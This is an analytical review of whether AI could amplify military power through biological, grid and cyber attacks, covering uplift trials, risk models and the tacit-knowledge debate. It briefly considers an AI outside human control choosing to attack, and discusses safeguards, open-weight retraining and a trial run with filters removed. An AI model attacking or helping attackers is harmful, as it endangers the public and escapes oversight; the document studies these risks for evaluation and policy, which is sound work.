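# AI-enabled biological, power-grid and cyber attacks as military amplifiers: plausibility and evidence

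## The claim and the premises it rests on

Some security researchers and officials argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could give an attacker far more military power than its soldiers, weapons and money would otherwise provide. AI would do this by helping the attacker develop biological weapons, black out power grids or break into military computer networks. Governments worked on such attacks long before AI could help. The new suggestion is that AI could make these attacks possible for actors who previously lacked the ability, or decisive for those who already had it.

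The claim has three versions, in which the attacker is a rival state, a terrorist group, or an AI system that is no longer under human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) lists all three as threats to national security.

In the small-group version, AI stands in for the scientists and hackers whom a terrorist organisation or a cult cannot recruit. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to estimate the risks of advanced AI, follows the writer Holden Karnofsky in reasoning that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give would-be attackers the missing skills. In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), a wiki page on ways AI might endanger humanity, Katja Grace and colleagues add that large projects have always needed many workers. This hampers anyone whose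 project most people would refuse to join, and an AI that does the work removes that obstacle.

A state already has an army, laboratories and hackers, so AI has to add a capability that these don't provide. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND called such a capability a "wonder weapon" in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Mitre's example was a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate with a cyber attack of its own.

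The last version of the claim involves no human attacker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a powerful AI outside human control as a new class of threat actor, which defence planners, used to human enemies, have not prepared for. It is harder to determine whether such a system could defeat armed forces than whether it could do damage.

### What counts as a military amplifier

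A military amplifier is something that lets an actor achieve military aims its existing forces could not achieve alone, such as taking ground, disabling an opponent's forces, or compelling a government to give way.

Soldiers usually say "force multiplier", and they use the term more loosely. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, *JP 1-02* (2005), defined it as a capability that "significantly increases the combat potential" of the force that employs it and so makes success more likely. Planners sometimes put a number on this. If satellite navigation lets a force do what would otherwise take a force five times as large, the multiplier is five. This is a problem for the small-group version of the claim, because a group without an army has no force to multiply, so the new capability has to achieve the aim more or less by itself.

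Many harmful events are not military amplifiers. On 3 January 2026, an arson attack cut power to about 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses in Berlin, and a temporary repair took until 7 January, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). DW (2026) reported that a far-left group claimed the attack and said its target was "the fossil fuel economy". The outage was the city's longest since 1945. It caused great expense and hardship but gave no armed force an advantage.

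The lights went out in Caracas while US forces were flying in to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise we have", as quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). The claim concerns this kind of use, in which a blackout accompanies a military operation. The cause of the blackout is disputed. US officials told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, while a commentary in CyberScoop criticized early coverage for treating cyber as the decisive cause.

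An amplifier in the strict sense lets an actor achieve an aim it could not have achieved otherwise, so a blackout can help an army without being an amplifier. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), argues that the raid depended on disabling Venezuela's air defences, which US forces could have done whether or not the grid was up. If so, the blackout made an achievable operation easier. Much military AI is an ordinary improvement of this kind. Software that speeds up logistics or sorts intelligence lets an army do what it already does, faster and with fewer people. The boundary is blurry, since enough small improvements can put a new aim within reach.

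### Five premises

For AI to act as a military amplifier through one of these attacks, five things have to be true of the same actor:

1. AI gives the actor an ability it lacked.
2. That ability was the bottleneck.
3. Safeguards and defences do not stop the attack.
4. The damage turns into military advantage.
5. The actor is willing to attack.

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Uplift depends on the actor's existing training and resources. Advice that greatly improves the prospects of a novice with no relevant training may already be familiar to an expert, and a state, which has staff, money and secure facilities, can often ask one of its own specialists instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore frames the issue as how much capability AI adds, to whom, and under what conditions.

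A bottleneck is the step that limits success, so help with the other steps changes little. AI models readily supply knowledge, but Mitre reminded the senators that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it. The senators also heard that advances in related fields are making the building easier. A weapon-maker also needs tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. In a cyber operation, the bottleneck may instead be operational capacity, the ability to organise people, access, timing and many different tasks.

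The premise about safeguards and defences covers barriers in two places, one of which is the AI model. Developers' safeguards are training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. Some developers have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both name biological and cyber weapons in their voluntary commitments, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes. Safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them. Brian Fishman writes in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that such models also run on fairly simple devices and that users can retrain them for harmful purposes.

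The other barriers are the target's defenses. A power company's engineers, for instance, have to protect its industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run equipment such as generators, pumps and switches. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage there because operators often update such systems late or never. They think attackers also have the advantage in biology, because diseases spread faster than cures can be developed.

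Much writing on AI misuse leaves out the fourth premise. The argument on the AI Impacts page, for example, is that faster development of dangerous technologies and wider access to them endanger humanity. That conclusion would hold if enough people died. But an attack adds to military power only if somebody uses the damage, either an army that moves while its opponent cannot respond or a government that extracts a concession.

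Willingness to attack is often absent, though it is easy to assume. A state has to consider retaliation. Terrorists do not always want as much violence as possible, and Fishman observes that many groups calibrate it carefully. For an AI system, the premise is that its goals would lead it to attack.

This structure is close to one that security analysts already use. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat = intent × capability. The premises about ability and the bottleneck concern capability, the premise about willingness concerns intent, and the premise about defences concerns vulnerability. Military advantage is one kind of consequence, and a hard one to achieve. Because the terms are multiplied, the risk is zero if any of them is zero.

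The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates this for a single actor. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They were plainly willing to attack, and nobody stopped them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult as having "limited expertise" and infer that a similar group with AI could do far worse. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives nearly the opposite account: the attackers had real scientific knowledge and considerable money, and still did not build a true weapon of mass destruction. If that account is correct, a lack of scientific knowledge did not hold Aum back, and an AI that supplied more of it would have changed little. The second premise would then fail, and the claim would fail for Aum even if every other premise held. The claim might still hold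 for a different actor that was held back by a lack of exactly the knowledge AI can supply.

Uncertainty compounds in the same way. Suppose each premise has a four-in-five chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. These figures are invented, but they show how a case that looks strong at every step can be less likely than not to hold as a whole. The probability rises with the number of possible attackers. If each of a hundred groups independently had a one per cent chance of meeting all five premises, the chance that at least one group did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 per cent. This gives people who worry about small groups a reason to care so much about how widely a capability spreads. For states, the argument depends more on what a particular government could do and what it would risk.

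The premises also are not independent of one another. The Federation of American Scientists calls its formula a heuristic and warns that attackers adapt to defences. A government that believed AI would bring it a quick and easy victory might become willing to attack for that reason, even if it was mistaken. Mitre warned the senators of this danger, saying that rivals' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities.

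### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), is the fullest statement of the worry. They describe AI as an "amplifier of terrorist capabilities" that could let individuals carry out attacks once limited to nation-states. They also distinguish two degrees of advantage for states. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, and a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance too. Superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, matters so much to them because it would speed up all later military invention.

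To counter terrorists, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes restricting access to advanced chips, the trained parameters of the strongest models, and dangerous capabilities. Between great powers, it predicts a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Others argue for only part of the claim. *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, by Kyle Hiebert, quotes the academic Roger Brent and two RAND colleagues, T. Greg McKelvey Jr. and Jason Matheny, who write that the remaining barriers to making disease agents "are falling apart". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that advanced AI would give a state a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* groups his view with those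 of people who expect the leader of an AI race to be able to neutralise its adversaries with little loss to itself. Participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, also named AI-enabled cyberweapons and the misuse of AI for chemical and biological attacks among the top priorities.

Doubters hold different positions. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "mirage" camp, which considers today's AI overhyped and would therefore question the first premise. A "normal technology" camp thinks AI is powerful but expects its effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, and expects people and institutions to remain the actors that matter. This camp can accept that AI helps human attackers while rejecting the idea of an AI that attacks on its own.

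John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI and the security technologist Bruce Schneier both played down the near-term danger of AI cyberattacks in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published soon after August 2025. Both were judging the models of 2025. Halstead noted that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks more usually cost hundreds of millions. He added that attacking the most important infrastructure would be very hard for AI because it involves such diverse tasks in such unfamiliar settings. Schneier expected AI to get better at attacking and called the interim "kind of scary", but thought defenders would gain more in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find.

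Grace and colleagues record a similar objection on the AI Impacts page, that if AI supplies more thinking of every kind, it should also speed up work to reduce the dangers. They also note that some of these arguments identify an effect without indicating its strength.

The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that AI systems might soon help both novices and experts work towards biological weapons, but that the evidence is limited and contested. Fishman, who used to direct research at the Combating Terrorism Center, takes the prospect of mass violence seriously but thinks it draws attention away from a more ordinary threat. A biological weapon has to be made, stored and distributed, and Fishman expects small groups to use AI first for targeted attacks with simple autonomous weapons, probably within a few years.

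## What "uplift" means and how it is measured

Measuring uplift means comparing an actor that has AI with the same actor without it. If a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing a task without an AI model and a 3 per cent chance with one, the uplift is one percentage point.

Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to use an AI model or to work with the internet alone, and attribute the difference in the groups' results to the model. They compare separate groups because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls this kind of randomised controlled trial (RCT) a human uplift study, but acknowledges that the name is a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

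### The choice of baseline

"Without AI" is hard to define. Researchers often let the comparison group use a search engine, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that volunteers may turn to commercial chatbots after hours. Either would make the two groups more alike and the uplift look smaller. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Uplift measured this way includes everything that chatbots have added since then.

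A developer could also compare its new model with those already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, at least for open-weight releases. If each of ten successive models added 10 per cent to its predecessor's risk, each increase would look modest, but the risk would end up 2.6 times as high as it began (1.1¹⁰). For the claim about military amplifiers, the relevant comparison is with no AI at all, because an attacker can pick whichever model works best.

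Studies also differ in which version of the AI they compare with the baseline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the risk that already existed from the risk posed by an AI as deployed, with its safeguards. The same model without its safeguards could give much more uplift, so a result means little unless researchers state which version they tested.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. It is also unclear how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to act on "material uplift"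 without giving a figure for what counts as material.

### Scores, information and total risk

People often confuse uplift with a model's test score, the availability of dangerous information, or the total risk of an attack.

A study at Amazon distinguished the quality of a model's answers from how much they helped people. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with little scientific training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some used only internet search, some used an unreleased model, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale in both groups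 that used the model.

Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the type of weapon. This exceeded the researchers' 10 per cent bar in all four domains, but material uplift appeared only in the radiological one. A good answer gives no uplift if the person could have found one nearly as good elsewhere or could not use it. Amazon then added safeguards, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

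The same study shows why access to dangerous information is a poor proxy for uplift. The model supplied technical instruction for at least 96 per cent of the AI-assisted plans in every domain, including the three where it made no material difference. A model could be more useful than a library because it finds the relevant part, adapts it to the user's situation and corrects mistakes.

Total risk also depends on how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered a case in which AI gave another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates the laboratory skill to make a dangerous virus, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. This change in risk is much smaller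 than the uplift in skill, mainly because Righetti assumes that fewer than one in a million people with the skill would try to use it in a given year.

Righetti estimates that the change still amounts to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, averaged over many years in nearly all of which nothing would happen. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the yearly chance with AI. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was that the yearly chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

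### From uplift to added harm

Suppose that attackers make N attempts a year, that each attempt succeeds with probability P₀, and that each success does damage D. Expected harm without AI is then N × P₀ × D. AI can raise the existing attackers' chance of success to P₁. It can also draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. If they make q × N new attempts, which succeed with probability P_AI, the harm that AI adds is:

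N × (P₁ − P₀) × D + q × N × P_AI × D

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage. Expected harm without AI is therefore $20 million a year. If AI raises these attackers' chance of success to 3 per cent, expected harm rises by $10 million. If it also enables newcomers to make 50 attempts, half the original number (q = 0.5), with a 1 per cent chance of success, that adds another $5 million. The total is then $35 million, of which $15 million is due to uplift.

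In this example, damage per success (D) stays fixed, so AI produces more successful attacks of the same size. AI could also make each successful attack more damaging. If it doubled D as well, the total would be $70 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms efficacy uplift, when attacks succeed more often, volume uplift, when there are more attacks, and target uplift, when attackers can take on larger or better-defended victims, for some of these effects.

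An average can hide which of these is happening. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $35 billion attack has the same expected harm, $35 million, as the small attacks in the example. The difference matters to a general because small losses spread over a year are unlikely to stop an army. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles rare extreme attacks poorly, and they suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some level.

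### Why bottlenecks matter

An attack usually takes several steps, and all of them have to work. If there are five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If AI makes one step certain to succeed, the chance rises to 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If one step is impossible for the attacker, the chance is zero however much AI helps with the other four.

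Modest help with every step can raise the overall chance of success more than perfect help with one. Raising all five steps from 50 to 60 per cent brings the total to nearly 8 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if a single step becomes certain. The effect also depends on who gets the help. If a well-equipped team is certain of four steps and has an even chance at the fifth, making the fifth certain doubles its chance of success from 50 to 100 per cent. The same help also doubles the weaker actor's chance, but only from about 3 to 6 per cent. A claim that AI "doubles" someone's chances is therefore of little use without the starting figure.

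Attackers can sometimes go around an obstacle. If one of the five steps has two independent routes, each with an even chance, that step succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the whole chain nearly 5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues warn that an attack model that omits such alternatives will understate the danger. Steps are also rarely independent, since a team good enough to get through one is more likely to get through the next. This can also make the real chance of success higher than the product of the separate chances.

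They argue that in biology, laboratory automation and AI design tools are already weakening the physical and hands-on barriers that currently limit the total.

### Ranking the evidence

Human trials are the best way to measure uplift because only they contain the comparison that defines it. Incidents come next because they involve real attackers and real defences. Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model, can prove that such help exists. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, measure uplift least directly, but they are quick to repeat on every new model.

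| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | How much a given model changed the performance of the people in the trial | How other people, later models or a complete attack would fare |
| Incidents | That a real attacker used AI, and what damage followed | Whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway |
| Expert red-teaming | That a model can give dangerous help | How much that help adds for a typical user |
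| Benchmarks | What a model can do on set tasks, and how fast it is improving | Whether a person could turn the answers into a result |

Benchmarks and trials can give conflicting results. In early 2025 an OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer a laboratory trial with 153 novices found that AI had no significant effect on completing a set of core tasks, according to an article by one of its organisers on the website of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The organiser thinks such trials may understate what AI can do in practice, because they also measure how well people use it. In this trial, 40 per cent of the participants never uploaded an image to the model. Developers released four new leading models during the trial, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

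"No significant effect" is also a weaker finding than "no effect". Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and the median study had 110 participants. In a trial of that size, split evenly, a model that doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent would produce about three extra successes, which could easily be luck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for these studies and that they should describe how AI changes the way people work. Such descriptions would reveal more about causes, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still needs some estimate of the effect's size.

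A trial that stops at planning also can't show whether the plans would work. Participants in the Amazon trial never carried out their plans, so their scores are experts' guesses.

Incidents avoid that artificiality, but the record is patchy because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Cyber incidents are at least plentiful. Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so nobody can check an estimate of biological risk against outcomes. They decline to give such an estimate. Experts in FAS (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and biology, add that variable data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set credible baselines.

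### Two estimates of cyber harm

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. Every model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The baseline figures come from historical data, mostly from before criminals made much use of AI, and a specialist reviewed each model's figures.

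The researchers estimated the effect of AI by asking how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five imaginary specialists.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm, and AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The results depend heavily on who made the estimates. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, and in some comparisons it was more than ten times as large. Neither group has a track record on this question, so it is hard to tell which is more accurate. The researchers advise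 against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to AI and that defenders did not respond.

State espionage was one of the two scenarios in which harm fell. In their rationales, the simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled operators and sometimes mislead them. But part of the fall seems to be a statistical artefact. The simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders states. A trial could not easily settle the question because, as the researchers point out, nobody can run a realistic one with elite state hackers attacking espionage targets.

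Anterola and colleagues started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divided this sum among ten kinds of attack and judged how much AI would add to each. For the more skilled criminal attacks, they also considered how often a model completed an intrusion on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack skills. They calculated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public.

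That total moves in step with the $500 billion baseline, whose 90 per cent range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range the added harm runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Other assumptions matter as much:

- A model that never completed the simulated intrusion would still add about $49.9 billion by the same method. Most of the estimate therefore rests on assumptions about high-volume, low-skill crime, and little of it on the measured ability to break into networks.
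- The headline figure gives defenders no benefit from AI. If their use of it cancelled three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
- For one class of attack, multiplying the chances of the individual steps gives an 8.4 per cent chance of success, while the cyber range gives 60 per cent. The headline uses the higher figure.

The headline calculation also omits any increase in existing attackers' success, although Anterola and colleagues' general formula allows for it. The calculation counts only new attempts, q × N × P_AI × D. In the invented example above, it would count $5 million of the $15 million that AI added.

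This omission matters most for states. The paper assumes that AI adds very little to state-level operations, because these need rare access to their targets, long-term stealth and a strategic purpose, which a model's technical skill does not supply. The two most sophisticated classes of attacker together account for only about $0.25 billion of the total, but that figure is based on the success rates of newcomers who attempt difficult attacks because of AI and mostly fail. The headline total leaves out governments that already had a capable hacking force and used AI to improve it, which are the kind the military claim is about. Both models also measure harm in money, so an intrusion that cost its victim little but left an air force without radar for an hour would barely register.

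## Practical skill in biology and trials with beginners

People disagree about whether the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is a lack of information or a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice. A chatbot may supply the missing information but do little to provide the skill. Biosecurity researchers argued about this for years from a handful of historical cases. Since late 2025, they have also had results from trials in which beginners worked in real laboratories, some with AI and some without.

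### The case that skill is the barrier

The idea of tacit knowledge in science goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that scientists rely on know-how that no written method contains. Applied to biological weapons, the argument is that work with living material takes more than instructions, because cells die, samples spoil and equipment behaves differently from one laboratory to the next. Scientists learn to cope with this slowly, by practice and usually alongside someone who already can. Much of what they learn never reaches a textbook or journal, so it isn't in the text AI models learn from either. A beginner with AI would therefore have better instructions but would still lack the skill to carry them out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, supports a version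 of this view, stating that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill and not knowledge.

Aum Shinrikyo is the main historical case. Before its sarin attack, the cult tried repeatedly from about 1990 to make and release biological agents, but caused no confirmed illness. Some argue that if a group with that much money and scientific training failed, a few untrained people with a chatbot should fail too.

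The Aum case is weak evidence about what the cult lacked and a poor test of whether advice can make up for inexperience, because several things went wrong at once and an adviser might have noticed some of them. Genetic tests years later showed that bacteria the cult sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 belonged to a vaccine strain that could not cause serious illness. That was a failure of information or supply, which better practical skill would not have fixed. The cult was also secretive and in a hurry, which hampers any research project.

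### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December, Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey Jr. (2025) argue that AI developers' safety assessments underrate the danger of a model that supplies only text, because the assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

They then question the concept of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains that they define it as knowledge people cannot easily articulate, so it is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. Their next premise is that the know-how for a technical project breaks down into separate abilities, which they call "elements of success", and that words can convey these abilities and language models can supply the words. To test this, they questioned three models from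 2024 about how to recreate a known human virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that AI can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who set off a bomb in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training, learned the chemistry from the internet and worked largely alone. His notes show that he chose between alternatives and dealt with repeated unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations scientists use with animal viruses. They also cite past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses as evidence that such work can be captured in writing.

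The argument depends heavily on the comparison between explosives and viruses, a judgment that other specialists could dispute. Chemicals, unlike living material, don't die or become infected. Breivik is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and Aum is a single failure. Together they suggest that the barrier is real but can be overcome, though two cases are too few to estimate how often a determined beginner would do so. Breivik also succeeded without AI. If determined amateurs can teach themselves from the web, tacit knowledge protects society less than people had hoped, but AI also has less to add.

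Brent and McKelvey also did not have anyone carry out the models' instructions. An expert who finds a set of instructions accurate has shown that the knowledge can be put into words. Neither that nor the definition of tacit knowledge establishes whether a beginner could act on the instructions. In the June 2025 draft of the paper, Brent and McKelvey complained that existing benchmarks overlook how AI can help people who are already skilled, and warned that it might be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

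*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, groups tacit laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days under supervision and weeks without it. Running a whole procedure in order, or recognising a common fault, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier for beginners. They object that people lump it together with skills a teenager can pick up, and then assume that a dangerous project needs all of them.

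They support this with the number of people who already have basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living organisms. But most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. The numbers show that basic skill is common, which is a reason not to rely on a shortage of it to prevent attacks, but they are little evidence of whether a beginner could acquire it alone with a chatbot.

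### The Active Site trial

The summer 2025 laboratory trial discussed earlier put beginners in almost exactly that position. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 participants, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The organisers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

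Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the machines, and pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before they were randomly assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous biological requests. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

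Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial. These were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The organisers chose them as a stand-in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
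|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The organisers had chosen the last row as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

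The trial had too few successes to estimate AI's effect precisely. The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76), or about 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −9 to +6 points. A method better suited to small counts widens it slightly, to about −10 to +7. The results are therefore compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, and also with AI lowering it considerably.

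The results are not compatible with the effect the organisers had planned for. They chose the trial's size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the AI of mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

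Other measures tended to favour the AI group. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the difference just missed statistical significance in the full sample (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without (P = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who gave up. People with AI also mastered the task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them, so AI seems to have helped people start and make progress even where it didn't help them finish.

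After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and accounts for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that people with AI succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people without it. The 95 per cent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helped at all.

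For the core tasks together, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the same model estimates 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1 because the model draws on tasks at which AI seemed to help when estimating its effect on the others. The estimate deserves less weight if one doubts that help with growing cells carries over to harder work.

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 8 and 16 per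 cent.

After 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak of human origin in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This modest revision is sensible, given how many questions the trial leaves unanswered. The estimate also covers laboratory accidents, and a trial with beginners has little bearing on those.

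### What held the beginners back

The low completion rates lend some support to the tacit knowledge argument, but the result for growing cells counts against it. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the beginners managed it with no mentor and no AI. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that people learn basic laboratory skills fairly quickly.

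Far more people failed at assembling DNA. Before doing any lab work, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 produced the right result, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate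 at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent that the original coding implied. The models had frequently given bad advice.

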